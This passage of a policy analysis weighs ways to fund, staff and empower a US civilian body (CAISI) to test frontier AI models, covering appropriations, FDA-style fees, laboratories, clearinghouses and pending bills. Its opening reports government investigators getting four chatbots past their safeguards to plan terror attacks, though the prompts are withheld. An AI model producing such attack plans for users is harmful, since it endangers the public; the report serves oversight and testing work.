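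One success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so the small number of tests does not undermine GAO's main finding. But so few tests provide little evidence of how often safeguards fail. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any true success rate above about 2.5 per cent. The tests also had no comparison group, so they are much stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than that the chatbots made an attack easier.

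GAO used the products as a customer would, so no developer could limit its questions or redact its report. METR lacked that independence when it investigated OpenAI. GAO also had to decide whether its findings were too dangerous to publish. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing them (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). GAO published the overall result but withheld the prompts, the instructions for the attacks and the names of the products in each test. A defence body could sometimes do the same instead of keeping a whole assessment secret.

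That caution made it harder for the developers to act on the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more details so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

GAO also published its findings months after the tests, by which time all four companies said they had improved their products. It made no recommendations, because it usually addresses them to government agencies. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety and wants Congress to consider stricter testing. GAO could repeat its covert tests on later products, but it could not use them to check the NSA's rulings before a model's release, because a customer's account gives no access to unreleased models. GAO would also need hacking specialists to judge such a model.

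## What would give a civilian body the capacity to do the work?

CAISI already has agreements to test unreleased models and some of the best technical staff in Washington, so the United States would not have to start from nothing. But the centre is short of money, people and legal authority, and most proposals would supply only one of these.

### Money from Congress

Congress usually funds an agency's work in two steps. An authorisation law sets up a programme and sets the amount it may receive, and an appropriation then provides the money, often less than the authorised amount. CAISI has no authorisation law. Its money for fiscal year 2026 came from an instruction that accompanied NIST's appropriation. The instruction, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI, so CAISI had no guaranteed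 minimum.

The president's request for fiscal year 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget. IFP puts the new budget at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by two NIST officials, shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Either sum would pay for IFP's limited version of the centre, but is only about a third of the $84 million IFP estimates for a fully equipped one. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, and House appropriators proposed slightly less than that.

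None of the new money had arrived by the start of December. Congress had passed no regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law runs until 11 December. Such laws generally keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, which for CAISI is about $10 million.

Another loan like the one CAISI had from the Technology Modernization Fund in 2025 and 2026 looks unlikely. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that both chambers want to give the fund $5 million for the whole government, half of what CAISI alone borrowed. The fund has also favoured full repayment since May 2025.

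In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, less than the president requested. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports instead that a House rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million. The committee's chairman also favours a higher figure, so the amount will probably change.

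The $100 million comes from the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer judged that the clause on state laws had "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress.

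At IFP's figure of $454,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 44 people, $28 million for about 62 and $100 million for about 220. The FAS memo on an enlarged CAISI proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. It proposes a further $155 million to $275 million for setting up the centre, including a computing facility that could withstand attack by a hostile state. CAISI could use the Energy Department's classified computers until that facility was ready. These sums are small beside the $81 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for those departments and agencies together.

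The administration could also act without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 per cent of its main research account. The Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. Appropriators might object to a large transfer because it would conflict with the "up to $10 million" in Congress's instruction, but an administration that wanted a bigger CAISI could have asked for their approval.

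Money can also fail to reach the agency Congress meant it for. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that the administration may delay or redirect funds for civilian research unless the spending bills prevent it.

### Fees from the industry

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, once had a similar shortage. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire hundreds of reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug review work.

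In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether the deadlines had made the reviews worse. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

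FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that they found no significant link after correcting the data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their errors and said the pattern remained. A 2012 study by Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may also take longer and pile up near the deadline, so the pattern wouldn't prove that rushed reviews caused the safety problems. The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is weaker than the evidence that fees sped up reviews.

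A fee of this kind avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old audit system, because a drug company pays the FDA but can't choose its reviewer. Companies still have influence because the FDA negotiates its targets with them every five years. For the first ten years, the law kept the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI fee with a similar restriction would pay for tests before release but not for investigating incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

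Drug companies accepted the fees because they could not sell a drug without approval and wanted that approval sooner. An AI developer can release a model without anyone's approval, so it has less reason to pay. CAISI would also have very few payers. If the five developers that have agreements with it split $84 million equally, each would owe about $17 million. If the scheme were voluntary, any one of them could leave and remove a fifth of the budget. Congress would probably have to make the fee compulsory.

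### Staff and expertise

New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. Special pay scales let NIST exceed the usual cap, but the law limits how many "critical technical experts" it can hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that limit for CAISI and then withdrew it. Even with higher pay, the government would not match the companies' offers, but Britain's experience suggests it doesn't have to, as long as the institute can hire quickly and give researchers interesting work.

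Secondments are faster. Other agencies can lend CAISI their employees, and an existing law lets universities and non-profits do the same. IFP considers this a stopgap that would not be enough even for its limited version of the centre. Seconded staff also take their experience with them when they return to their employers.

A foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships that NIST struggles to fund on its own. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, introduced in two successive Congresses, would set up such a foundation as a non-profit that could take money from companies and philanthropists. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the foundation could not sustain technical work on the scale the Commerce Department needs. If AI developers became its main donors, they would be helping to fund the people who test their models.

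The federation would prefer to create a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run institution that works mainly for a government sponsor. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, is one. An FFRDC can pay more than a government office and lets researchers publish, which many in industry can't do freely. A prototype with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a comparison for the full version, the federation cites a software institute with about 700 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million.

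The Commerce Department could set up such a laboratory under existing purchasing rules, but Congress would have to fund it every year. The department would first have to show that no existing organisation could meet the need. It would also need enough expertise of its own to evaluate the laboratory's work. The department's only FFRDC, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice to the operating contract. At that pace, a laboratory announced in January 2027 might open in the middle of 2028, by which time developers will have released several more generations of models.

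The laboratory would therefore need a stronger CAISI alongside it, as the proposal states. Some existing FFRDCs have also taken on work beyond their original mission, and when the Energy Department tried to supervise its FFRDCs more closely, there were complaints of micromanagement.

### Legal authority

Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by writing it into law, but neither of the main bills would give it a right to see a model. Two senators from each party introduced the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) in February. The bill defines the centre's mission as helping agencies and companies develop voluntary best practices, and CAISI would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information".

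S. 3952 gives CAISI 17 functions, including studying weaknesses in the supply of computer chips and listing occupations that need AI training. These could easily take up the time of a staff of 30. The functions require the centre to publish tools and guidelines, but not its assessments of particular models, so the administration could keep the assessments secret and still carry out every function.

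Establishing the body in law would still bring some stability and might help with recruitment, but the protection would be limited. Congress had established USAID in law, and the Trump administration dismantled it anyway.

Some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would keep it in the Commerce Department but have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls only for a study of moving CAISI.

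Transformer reports that members have also discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety, as similar duties did at the Minerals Management Service and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, so it could help meet a shortage. The Department of War could offer classified information and money, but CAISI would become part of a defence body. Any move would also disrupt a centre that has had several directors in one year.

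Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a plan that goes further, though in October it was an outline rather than a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan under which NIST would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have to give qualified testers access and pass an independent audit before releasing a covered model. This would directly address the shortage of legal authority, but it would also add work, so it would need to come with more testers.

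### Sharing the work

Another proposal would leave the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark and let outsiders check it. The Federation of American Scientists memo on EO 14409 suggests that the Defense Department appoint existing federally funded research and development centres as assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access to models.

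According to the memo, another assessor would add time and cost, but this would be manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. Those contracts also limit the centres' independence. The centres have little reason to please developers, who don't fund them, but they do depend on the defence agencies for money, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They would probably catch technical errors in the benchmark, but would be less likely to challenge the NSA over whether a threshold suited the agency's own interests.

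A clearinghouse would address private evaluators' dependence on developers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect developers' fees in a common fund and assign an auditor to each audit. The Gujarat experiment supports both the common fund and the assignment of auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that direct government testing is less attractive because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, although that pressure would have to reach the audits through the auditors.

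Because the fees would be opt-in, a developer with something to hide could decline, and careful companies would pay for a system that didn't cover the others. California's new law offers developers a modest advantage in court if they volunteer for an audit, and Congress could offer a larger one. The clearinghouse could also ease the shortage of qualified auditors by offering them steady work, but that would take years.

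### The case for leaving the work where it is

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations.

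The bill would use existing staff, buildings and clearances, while the civilian alternative could take years and hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a strong argument for having the NSA run cyber tests, but a much weaker one for the chemical, biological and radiological tests the bill also assigns to it, where it has no comparable expertise. Congress could instead give CAISI the same power to compel access and tell the NSA to help.

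Developers have the models first and have far more computing power. If they continued to do most of the testing, a civilian body could concentrate on checking their methods and repeating the most important tests. But it would still need people skilled enough to choose those tests.

A well-staffed evaluator can work faster than a short-staffed one. The FDA reviewed drugs much more quickly after it hired more reviewers, and it didn't have to weaken the requirement for approval. Speed is important because companies and some officials worry that testing will slow releases. David Sacks fought to cut the review in EO 14409 from 90 days to 30, and even a month matters when competitors release new models every few weeks. Delay can also leave hospitals and banks waiting for a model that could help them fix their systems.

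Gottheimer's bill protects companies from delay in another way, by letting them release a model if the government misses its deadline. The drug law doesn't let a company sell a medicine just because a decision is late. Under Gottheimer's rule, companies might be able to release dangerous models because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

### What the new Congress could pass

The Congress elected in November takes office in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills the old Congress has not passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

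Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, which means winning over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger AI regulation, thinks the first target is probably achievable. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But he doubts that Congress could override a veto of a strong AI law without another shock like the Hugging Face attack.

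More money for CAISI should be the easiest part. President Trump has already requested $27 million or $28 million. Congress could provide more in a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto. It could also change "up to" to "no less than", or require CAISI to resume publishing its assessments. Wiblin considers proper funding for CAISI the most obvious thing to include in such a deal.

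A law that made CAISI permanent but kept its work voluntary also has a good chance of passing, given the unanimous committee vote. Compulsory testing is much less likely because Trump has opposed binding rules. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill shows the idea has some Republican support, but one cosponsor is far fewer than 31 votes. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract larger majorities, though he is less sure of these than of stricter controls on chip exports.

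Democrats also disagree about who should lead. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to keep their own committees in control of the subject. Trahan is reworking a frontier AI bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes might please Democrats but make it harder to win the Republican votes she needs.

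The two parties still cooperate. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton and the president's science adviser to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Congressional committees can also hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature.

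CAISI will most likely grow and gain a firmer basis in law, but still depend on developers for access to their models. To test a model whose developer refused, it would need another law and a president willing to sign it.

| Remedy | Shortage it would meet | Shortage it would leave | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriation | Money, and some staff and computing | Legal access; influence over decisions | Requested; stopgap funding until 11 December |
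| Industry fees | Money | Legal access, unless the law also requires testing | Used for drugs; an opt-in version proposed for AI |
| Higher pay and secondments | Staff and expertise | Money; legal access | Partly allowed already |
| NIST foundation | Fellowships and partnerships | Core funding; legal access | Bill introduced |
| National AI laboratory | Expertise and research capacity | Legal access; CAISI's own ability to judge the work | Proposal |
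| Writing CAISI into law | Stability | Legal access; most of the money | House bill passed in committee; Senate bill introduced |
| Moving CAISI | Possibly computing and classified knowledge | Legal access | House bill asks for a study |
| Licensed private auditors | Outside staff and expertise | The government's own expertise; a duty to act on findings | Draft |
| Compulsory access for civilian testers | Legal authority | Money and staff | Cantwell's outline |
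| FFRDCs as assessors | Cleared experts to check the NSA's benchmark | CAISI's own shortages; independence from defence agencies | Proposal |
| Clearinghouse | Money for auditors; independence from developers | Access to developers that stay out; a small supply of auditors | Proposal |
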